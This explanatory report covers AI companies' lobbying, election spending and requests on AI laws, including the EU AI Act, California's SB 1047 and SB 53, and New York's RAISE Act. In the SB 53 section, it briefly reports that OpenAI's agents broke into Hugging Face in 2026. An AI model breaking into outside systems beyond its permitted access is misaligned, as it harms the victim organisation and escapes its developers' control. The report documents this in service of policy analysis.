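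After the changes, both institutes' priorities looked more like the companies' safety frameworks, which focused on weapons and cyberattacks and left out discrimination. This does not show that the companies caused the change, since both governments had their own political reasons and Anthropic had asked the White House to preserve the American institute's ability to test models.

More of the testing may now move to the intelligence agencies. Broadband Breakfast describes voluntary tests run by the National Security Agency under an executive order of June 2026, while OpenAI has suggested that the renamed centre could host federal testing. An intelligence agency can compare a model's abilities with classified knowledge of real attacks, which no company or university could do alone, but it is also likely to publish less of its findings.

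## How do AI companies try to influence policy, and what do they spend?

AI companies lobby officials, publish policy proposals, fund research, hire people from government and pay for election campaigns. US law requires them to report their lobbying in some detail, but the industry now spends much more on elections, where some donors can stay anonymous. Two rival networks, one opposed to strict rules for AI and the other in favor of them, spent about $117 million on the US midterm elections of November 2026, according to figures in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Both networks are financed largely by technology money.

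### What the public can find out

How much outsiders can learn about a company's influence depends on how it spends its money.

| Channel | What the public can see | What usually stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Registered lobbying | Spending, topics, bills and agencies contacted | Which officials the lobbyists met and what they asked for |
| Super PACs | Donors and spending | Who funded a donor that is itself a non-profit |
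| Dark-money groups | Spending on advertisements for or against candidates | Donors |
| Trade associations | The association's lobbying | How much each member paid for it |
| Policy papers | The published text | Drafts and advice sent to officials privately |
| Funded research | Whatever the researchers disclose | Funding they do not mention |
| Hiring | Registered lobbyists, and some officials' past employers | Informal advice |

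In the United States, a company that employs lobbyists must file a report every three months listing the bills and topics they worked on, but not the company's position on them. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) adds that declared spending does not show whether the company changed any decision. Employees have to register as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time for the company on lobbying, so a chief executive who only occasionally asks the president for a favour does not have to register.

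A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates, but it must name its donors. A dark-money group is a non-profit that can also spend on elections, if politics is not its main purpose, and can usually keep its donors secret. If it gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC's report names only the non-profit. For example, the non-profit Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to an affiliated super PAC in one reporting period, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Federal contractors may not give to super PACs, so companies that sell to the government have another reason to use non-profits.

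Some influence never appears in spending reports. When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, the group did not plan to lobby, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). But the Forum argues in its papers for a particular kind of safety framework, and officials read them. That year, its members and several philanthropists also set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. The money supports work that governments need, but researchers who hope for another grant have a reason to soften their criticism of the companies.

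People also move between the companies and government. *AI Lobby Expands* reports that OpenAI's outside lobbyists in 2024 included Norm Coleman, a former Republican senator. In 2025 Anthropic hired Elizabeth Kelly, who had been the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which tested Anthropic's models. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic the same year. In the other direction, Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, to advise the White House on AI policy. Governments and companies both need people with this experience, but an official who hopes to work for a company later may hesitate to act against its interests.

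### Lobbying in Washington

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, more than any other large technology company, as Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. The table compares this with recent figures for Google and Microsoft from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and for the other companies from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

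| Company | Quarter of 2026 | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | July–September | $5.9 million |
| Google | April–June | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | April–June | $2.69 million |
| Nvidia | July–September | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | July–September | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | July–September | $1.53 million |

Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent a company record on lobbying that quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts their combined spending at about $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. But the amounts in the companies' filings add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to differences in how the companies account for lobbying. Those differences make it harder to compare Nvidia with Anthropic, but they should not change the sum of the reported amounts, so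 the individual filings are safer to rely on than POGO's total.

Of these three companies, Nvidia has increased its lobbying most steeply, from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025, according to Infobae. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year. Its quarterly spending has grown about fortyfold in the three years since. In the first quarter of 2026, when it was fighting the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, it spent $1.6 million, up from $360,000 a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.64 million and OpenAI spent $3.75 million, based on the half-year totals in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* plus the latest quarter.

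These amounts are small for such large companies. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about 12 cents on lobbying for every $1,000 of revenue. But AI companies can afford far more lobbyists than most of their critics can. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026 (Fortune, 2026), more than one for every two members of Congress. Many of them presumably also work on other subjects, such as privacy and tax. Civil-society groups that lobby on AI typically spend in the low six figures a year, according to Truthout, while a large defence or technology firm may spend millions.

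More than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, according to a study by the campaign group Public Citizen described in *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026). Most of them worked for corporate interests, which can conflict with each other. The Recording Industry Association of America, whose members want payment when AI developers use their music, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. Bloomberg Government found that a group representing songwriters and publishers paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic did.

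UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) lists the topics in the third-quarter lobbying filings. Anthropic lobbied on children's online safety, chip exports and who should pay for data centres' electricity. OpenAI's topics included copyright, government assessments of cybersecurity risks, and protection from antitrust law when companies share information. That protection could help rivals warn one another about a dangerous model, but could also help them coordinate in ways that reduce competition.

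According to PYMNTS, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the Financial Times that the lobbying was as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support for the industry. The filings don't record which side a company took, so they can't be used to confirm this.

### Lobbying in Brussels

Companies that lobby the European Union (EU) join its transparency register and estimate how much they spend on lobbying each year. Commissioners, their advisers and senior officials must publish their meetings with lobbyists. The public can therefore see which official met Google and on what subject, information that US filings do not include. However, companies report their spending less often than in the US, and the figures are their own estimates.

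In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, counted 733 digital industry companies and associations in the register. Together these declared spending €151 million a year on lobbying, about a third more than in 2023. Meta declared the most, at €10 million. The total covers all the industry's lobbying, including on online advertising and app stores, so only part of it concerns AI.

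### The two election networks

Leading the Future, a super PAC that began in August 2025, wants Congress to replace state AI laws with a single, light set of national rules. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) describes how the group copied its structure from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used to reward and punish candidates in 2024. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* reports that Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, is also a spokesman for Fairshake.

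One affiliate, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. A non-profit arm, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. It announced a $10 million advertising campaign for national rules that would override state laws (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

The network said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee's official filing showed $50.3 million, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The larger figure covers the whole network and may include money that donors had promised but not yet paid. By June 2026, the research group OpenSecrets had counted more than $75 million (WYSU, 2026).

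Public First, led by former members of Congress Brad Carson (a Democrat) and Chris Stewart (a Republican), supports stricter regulation. Its non-profit, Public First Action, announced a $20 million gift from Anthropic in February 2026. By September it had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Anthropic's gifts thus totaled about $40 million, seven times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year.

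Public First campaigns for AI companies to disclose more, but it raises its money through a non-profit that can hide its donors. This gives its opponents grounds for complaint, and HR NEWS calls it the group's own "transparency problem". Anthropic announced its first gift, and NDTV Profit names Amodei as another donor, but voters have no full list of who gave the other $40 million. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules for AI, also has a non-profit that can hide its donors. It has still been more open than Public First about its main funders, because its best-known donors gave through a super PAC that had to name them.

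A third group, Guardrails Alliance, started in June to oppose Leading the Future. Its backers include union members and AI safety researchers (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). In July it had nearly $400,000, compared with about $31 million for Leading the Future.

### Company money and personal money

Whether a frontier company appears to be a large political donor depends partly on whether you count its executives' gifts. Here are some of the largest sums.

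| Donor | Amount | Recipient | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $40 million | Public First Action | The company's |
| Meta | "Tens of millions" pledged | A super PAC of its own for state elections | The company's |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | Leading the Future | Their own |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $25 million in 2025 | Leading the Future | Their own, as investors |
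| Elon Musk | More than $445 million | Election spending on all issues | His own |

Musk spent far more than the AI networks, but he supported Republicans for many reasons, and nobody can say how much of it concerned xAI. Andreessen and Horowitz also gave much more than the table shows. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts their political donations at $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and those of OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, at $50 million.

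OpenAI told its staff in February 2026 that the company itself did not give to super PACs or politically active non-profits, because it wanted to control its own political spending. That statement did not cover ballot campaigns, and a month earlier OpenAI had promised $10 million to one in California about children's use of chatbots.

Critics answer that Brockman helps run OpenAI, owes much of his fortune to it and would benefit if it faced fewer rules. They have a good case, since lawmakers who learn that OpenAI's president is funding their opponents are unlikely to care whether the money is his or the company's. But executives have political rights of their own, and many of OpenAI's staff objected to Brockman's support for Leading the Future. He withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* dates the withdrawal to September.

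Likewise, Amodei's personal gifts add to Anthropic's influence, and the company's public announcement of its own gift does not reduce the conflict of interest.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI developers, executives and investors to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark-money groups before the midterms. The centre campaigns for tighter limits on political money. Its total excludes lobbying. It includes money from both sides of the argument over regulation, so not all of it was spent to weaken the rules. The centre also names OpenAI as a donor, which contradicts OpenAI's account unless the centre is treating Brockman's gifts as the company's.

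Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. These figures contradict Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

### What the midterm spending achieved

Leading the Future supported 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 (85 per cent) won, compared with ten of Public First's 17 (59 per cent). NDTV Profit published these figures when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

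The comparison makes Leading the Future look more effective than it was, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and were likely to win without its money. Both networks concentrated on the primaries, in which parties choose their candidates. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept that HR NEWS summarises.

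Leading the Future's most expensive race of the autumn was in South Carolina. Miller and colleagues report that its Republican affiliate and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million there to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator. She lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Democrats did well across the country, so her defeat does not show that voters rejected her because of AI money.

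The networks fought each other most directly in a Democratic primary in New York, where one candidate was Alex Bores, who had written the state's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him, Public First spent $15 million to help him, and he lost. Bores blamed AI "oligarchs", but AI-funded groups had spent more to support him than to oppose him. One race cannot show how the spending affected the result, since voters also had other reasons to choose between the candidates.

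Public First helped Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado, win seats in the House of Representatives.

Winning candidates may disappoint the groups that backed them. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship. Public First also advertised for him, because he seemed to oppose a federal law that would override state AI rules. Donalds later supported the kind of state rules that Leading the Future's funders oppose.

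Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) in June that it was too early to call either strategy a success or a failure. Fortune judged that the companies were getting very little in return. But election results cannot show whether the money frightened lawmakers who were never attacked. A state senator who saw what happened to Bores might drop an AI bill without leaving any record of why. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, thinks Leading the Future meant to intimidate lawmakers in this way.

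Such fear could plausibly influence policy. Soon after the advertisements against Bores began in late 2025, Transformer reported that New York's governor was considering a weaker version of his bill. But this does not prove that the advertisements influenced her, since companies were also lobbying her directly.

Public opinion may have limited the effect of this spending. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, argues that lawmakers will now fear voters more than AI donors. But opponents of regulation need less political support than its supporters do, because a bill must pass both houses and avoid a presidential veto. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate. The group plans to keep spending in the 2028 campaign, according to UA.News' *AI-linked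 committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit to find out who was funding some of its critics. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, was suing to stop it from becoming a more conventional for-profit company. OpenAI suspected that he was also backing some of the non-profits opposing the change. OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven of these non-profits, according to NBC News.

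OpenAI sent one subpoena to Encode, a small group that had supported California's law on frontier AI. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena to his home while he and his wife were having dinner. OpenAI wanted his private messages about the law and information about Musk. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode and OpenAI was using the Musk lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, another non-profit critical of OpenAI, said the company wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices and former employees his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

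Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief in support of Musk's case, so OpenAI had good reason to ask why Encode got involved and who was funding it. He called subpoenas a normal part of litigation and said that deputies often serve them as a second job. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on keeping to its mission, was less comfortable and wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

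OpenAI's question about funding was reasonable. Musk had funded another recipient, the Future of Life Institute, and a court may need to know whether a supposedly independent group is working for one side. OpenAI's demand for Calvin's messages about a state law is harder to justify, because the law had little to do with whether OpenAI could change its corporate structure. A large company can also afford a legal dispute much more easily than a non-profit with a handful of employees. Even if OpenAI intended only to defend itself against Musk, other small groups might hesitate to oppose it.

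## What have companies asked for when specific laws were being written?

AI companies' letters to legislators show what they wanted from particular laws, which was sometimes less regulation than they called for in public. Showing that a request changed a law is harder, because several companies often ask for the same thing and legislators have their own reasons for amending bills. The best evidence is a dated request, a matching amendment and a legislator who confirms the connection. Such evidence exists for California's SB 1047 but not for most other AI legislation.

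### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants. A general-purpose model can do that and many other tasks, so lawmakers had to decide whether to count the model itself as high-risk. If they did, its developer would have to meet strict requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight.

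OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper on the draft AI Act in September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023) published the paper in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, along with records he obtained through freedom-of-information requests. The table compares OpenAI's main requests with the version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023.

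| OpenAI's request | What happened by June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Parliament put them in a separate category with fewer duties |
| Drop an amendment that made a system high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work | Parliament's version left it out |
| Exempt uses in hiring and education that only assist people, such as drafting a job description | Lawmakers added an exemption for systems with no material effect on decisions |
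| Let developers make safety updates quickly, without a long official assessment | No reported change |

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a civil-liberties group, told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for". The changes closely match the requests. The final Act, adopted in 2024, also kept a separate category for general-purpose models and an exemption for systems that do not materially influence decisions. But Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose systems, and ChatGPT's success made lawmakers reconsider how to treat these models. The released documents do not show whose arguments persuaded the lawmakers.

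In public, OpenAI was asking for more regulation. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to withdraw the licence. The same month he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he soon took the threat back. Someone could consistently want licences for a few extremely powerful systems and lighter rules for GPT-3, the model OpenAI was selling in 2022. OpenAI also told Perrigo that it had written the paper at the request of EU policymakers, and that the Act had changed a lot since. But Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, noted that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures and then objected when lawmakers tried to make them a legal minimum.

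OpenAI reasonably argued that a model's danger depends on how people use it, and safety engineers who criticise the company say the same. An employer who drafts job advertisements with GPT-3 does less harm than one who lets it reject applicants. But neither employer can see what data OpenAI used to train the model or how OpenAI tested it. If the law puts every duty on employers, they can't meet them all without OpenAI's help.

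### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which it defines broadly to include serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act.

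OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Google had complained about the drafts and warned when it signed that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it did not take on the commitments on copyright and transparency.

The Code narrowed the Act's list of risks. Early drafts required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights to a list of additional risks that companies could consider. The final Code requires a full assessment of four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must still think about fundamental rights when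 they look for other systemic risks, but each company decides whether it has found one. A developer that decides its model's racial bias is not a systemic risk therefore does not have to assess it under the Code.

The four risks are close to those in the companies' own safety frameworks, so signatories already do much of what they commit to under the Code. The Code does add something for OpenAI, which had dropped persuasion from its thresholds three months before the final version appeared. Developers had special workshops with the experts who drafted the Code, so they had a better chance than most campaign groups to argue for a short list of risks. That access makes it plausible that they influenced the list, but it does not show that discrimination was removed because a company asked.

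### SB 1047 and Anthropic's amendments

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and give "reasonable assurance" that it would not cause a catastrophe. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would issue guidance, and the state could sue a careless developer before anyone was hurt. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly called these requirements "not onerous", partly because they covered so few models.

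Anthropic (2024) disagreed, and told the Assembly's appropriations committee in a letter on 23 July that it would support the bill only if legislators accepted all its amendments. It wanted developers to publish a safety plan but decide its contents themselves. Under its amendments, the state could punish developers for failing to follow the plan or for lying about it, and could act against an imminent catastrophe. Otherwise, the state would have to wait until harm occurred, when a court could hold a poor plan against the developer.

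Anthropic argued that an AI developer should share responsibility for some crimes committed by its users if it did not take reasonable care. It reasoned that courts do not blame a laptop manufacturer when a terrorist uses its product to plan an attack, because the manufacturer cannot prevent this, whereas an AI developer can train its model to refuse. The proposal would let courts make Anthropic pay for some of its users' crimes, which is hard to explain as a way of saving money.

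The table below shows what happened to some of Anthropic's requests. The last column shows the position under SB 53, the lighter law California passed in 2025.

| Anthropic's request | SB 1047 after its August amendments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Accepted, but another agency took over some of its powers | No new regulator |
| Penalise poor safety practices only after a catastrophe | Mostly accepted, though the state could still seek court orders earlier | Fines for breaking disclosure rules or the company's own framework |
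| Let courts consider the quality of the safety plan after a catastrophe | Included | Not included |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | Rejected | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Protect fewer whistleblowers | Rejected | Protects employees who work on these risks |

Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" to SB 1047 and addressed the main concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry, according to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*. Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. The company thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain. Fortune (2024) called this cautious support, and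 Anthropic never fully endorsed the bill.

Critics think Anthropic removed the most useful part of the bill. In ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle*, de Castro e Silva objects that the revised bill dealt with safety only after damage had occurred, whereas the original was supposed to make products safe before release. Anthropic replied that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so regulators might force the whole industry to adopt bad ones. Its own safety policy was less than a year old and had proved ambiguous when the company first applied it.

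Anthropic may have been right about how immature the science was, but its alternative, the threat of paying damages, works poorly when a company causes more harm than it can pay for. If an AI-assisted pandemic cost $1 trillion, all the cash Anthropic held in September 2026 would cover about 13 per cent of the damage. A company that faces nothing worse than bankruptcy has too little reason to guard against the worst outcomes. Anthropic partly acknowledged this problem in July, when it wrote that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks.

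### OpenAI's opposition and the veto

OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 on the day Anthropic sent its second letter. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier models because weapons and competition with China are national concerns. He thought that federal agencies had more expertise and that state agencies would compete with them for the few specialists. He also warned that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California.

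Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, though Kwon did object to giving California's attorney general and a new state board power over national-security risks. He did not argue that any of the precautions was bad. SB 1047 was also less demanding than the federal licensing Altman had recommended to the Senate the year before.

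Kwon named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. One would give official backing to the US AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to computing for researchers, and the third would fund AI education. None of them would have required OpenAI to test a model before releasing it. He also praised President Biden's executive order on AI, which required the largest developers to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order five months after Kwon praised it, so if California had followed OpenAI's advice and left regulation to Washington, it would soon have had very little federal regulation to rely on.

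Meta, the largest American developer of open models, which anyone can download and change, also opposed the bill. It argued that developers of such models could not take responsibility for what other people did with them. Elon Musk supported the bill, even though it would have covered his company xAI.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state senate, he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might become just as dangerous, and that it did not take into account whether a model was used in a risky setting such as critical infrastructure. He disagreed with OpenAI that California should leave these risks to the federal government, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act (Newsom, 2024).

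Newsom's stated reasons leave it unclear why he vetoed SB 1047. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and does not consider where people use them. SB 53 requires much less of developers, so the burden on the industry probably mattered to him as well. In his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But the companies were not alone in asking for a veto. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Assembly's speaker that "substantial problems" remained after the amendments, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had publicly criticised the bill.

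### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts how California should regulate frontier AI. Their report shaped SB 53, which he signed on 29 September 2025 (O'Melveny, *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation*, 2025). Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

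Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. It said it preferred federal rules, but that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the technical mandates in SB 1047. The law was close to what Anthropic had proposed in a July 2024 letter, except that it left out the liability the company had been willing to accept. Nothing in the public record shows that the letter led to this result, and the experts' report and the veto of SB 1047 also pointed towards disclosure. The law required little change from Anthropic, which already published a framework, but it obliged more secretive rivals to publish theirs.

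OpenAI tried to make compliance easier. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom dated 11 August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), asked him to treat developers as compliant with California's requirements if they had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The letter did not mention SB 53 by name, although the legislature was debating it at the time. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the Code and had committed itself to federal testing, so it would have counted as compliant from the first day.

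The request is sensible in that a company should not have to write up the same test twice for two governments. But a federal testing agreement is voluntary and mostly confidential, whereas SB 53 requires companies to publish a framework and protects employees who report dangers. A company with only the federal agreement would have counted as compliant without publishing a framework or providing those protections.

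California accepted a small part of this idea. SB 53 lets the emergency services office accept federal rules in place of its own incident reports if those rules are at least as strict, but signing an agreement does not exempt a developer from the rest of the law. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" (quoted in Matsui 2025, a letter against pre-emption by a member of Congress from California). The clause resembles OpenAI's earlier request, but no legislator has confirmed a link between the two, whereas Wiener confirmed one for Anthropic's amendments.

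After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once fought. The law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, because it counts a loss of control as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. On 21 August the company proposed extending the law to models still in training or under evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Under the proposal, developers would have to watch for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

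Nathan Calvin of Encode, whose messages about SB 53 OpenAI had once subpoenaed, welcomed the proposal. He thought it would help if OpenAI told lawmakers that a model can be dangerous before release. He also found it "a little funny" that the company now described itself as a supporter of the law. The proposal went against OpenAI's immediate interest because it would have required the company to disclose accidents like its own. But OpenAI made it in the last days of the legislative session, when anything was unlikely to pass.

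### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Unlike SB 53, it banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". A first violation could cost $10 million.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that month that the company had taken no official position on RAISE but worried about the effect of large fines on smaller companies. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor in the state senate, replied that he had written the bill to exclude smaller companies. Clark's concern was also odd because Anthropic had argued in 2024 that a threshold of $100 million in training costs would largely spare small firms, and RAISE used a similar threshold.

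Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the same deadline Anthropic had opposed in California. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result. The Next Web describes OpenAI as a supporter of the New York law and a similar one in Illinois.

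Lobbying and the advertisements against Alex Bores may have influenced Hochul, but she also had a simpler reason to copy California, which was to avoid giving companies two sets of rules.

### How the laws define a catastrophe

SB 53 and the RAISE Act adopted the companies' practice of defining safety by a short list of extreme harms, but not the companies' numbers. The table compares the definitions in the two state laws, the vetoed bill and the EU's Code.

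| Text | How large the harm must be | How the model must contribute |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | Weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, crimes with little human oversight, or similarly grave harm |
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Expert-level help with such weapons, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or escape from human control |
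| RAISE Act, as first passed | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | Such weapons, or a serious crime without meaningful human intervention |
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | Such weapons, cyberattack, loss of control or harmful manipulation |

The final version of New York's RAISE Act largely follows the definition of catastrophe in California's SB 53. An AI-assisted chemical attack that seriously injured 60 people would meet SB 53's definition, but not the one in the RAISE Act as first passed. It also would not count under OpenAI's own framework, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, so SB 53 holds OpenAI to a stricter definition than its own.

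If a model helped criminals steal $1,000 from each of two million people over a year, the losses would total $2 billion, but the thefts probably wouldn't count as "one incident" under the definition. The definition also excludes discrimination, which California regulates separately.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so it would not cover a lawful military operation in which a frontier model helped to kill 60 people. Anthropic had asked for a similar exclusion from SB 1047, covering military and intelligence operations that serve US national-security objectives, because it thought Congress, not a state, should debate military AI. Any supplier to the Pentagon benefits from SB 53's exclusion, although a state has little power over the armed forces anyway.

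The narrow definition of safety came partly from outside the companies. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group concerned about human extinction, was a sponsor of SB 1047. But the bill's main tool, the safety plan, came from the companies. Anthropic told legislators in July 2024 that these plans were "broadly similar in spirit" to the frameworks it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted.

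### The fight over federal pre-emption

Pre-emption is when a federal law or order stops states from making or enforcing their own rules. It can take different forms. For example, California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, and New York gives them 72 hours. If Congress set a federal "ceiling" of seven days, it would replace both deadlines, and New York would get its reports later than before. A "floor" of seven days would require California's developers to report sooner but leave New York's 72-hour deadline in place. A moratorium would suspend the state deadlines without replacing them.

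The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 as part of a budget bill. The Financial Times reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were lobbying for it. Amodei opposed it in a New York Times article, calling it too blunt, and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium from the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Republicans tried to revive the idea in November, as Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reports, but failed again.

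Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that a president cannot cancel state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, a law against discrimination by automated systems. Musk had backed a different law, on catastrophes. Colorado replaced the AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled.

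In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan tried to combine pre-emption with federal safety rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes their first draft, from June. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told Gizmodo that the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling". In July they introduced a later version, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still set rules for companies that use AI and pass protections for children. According to Obernolte's office, California Democrat Scott Peters supported the bill as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork".

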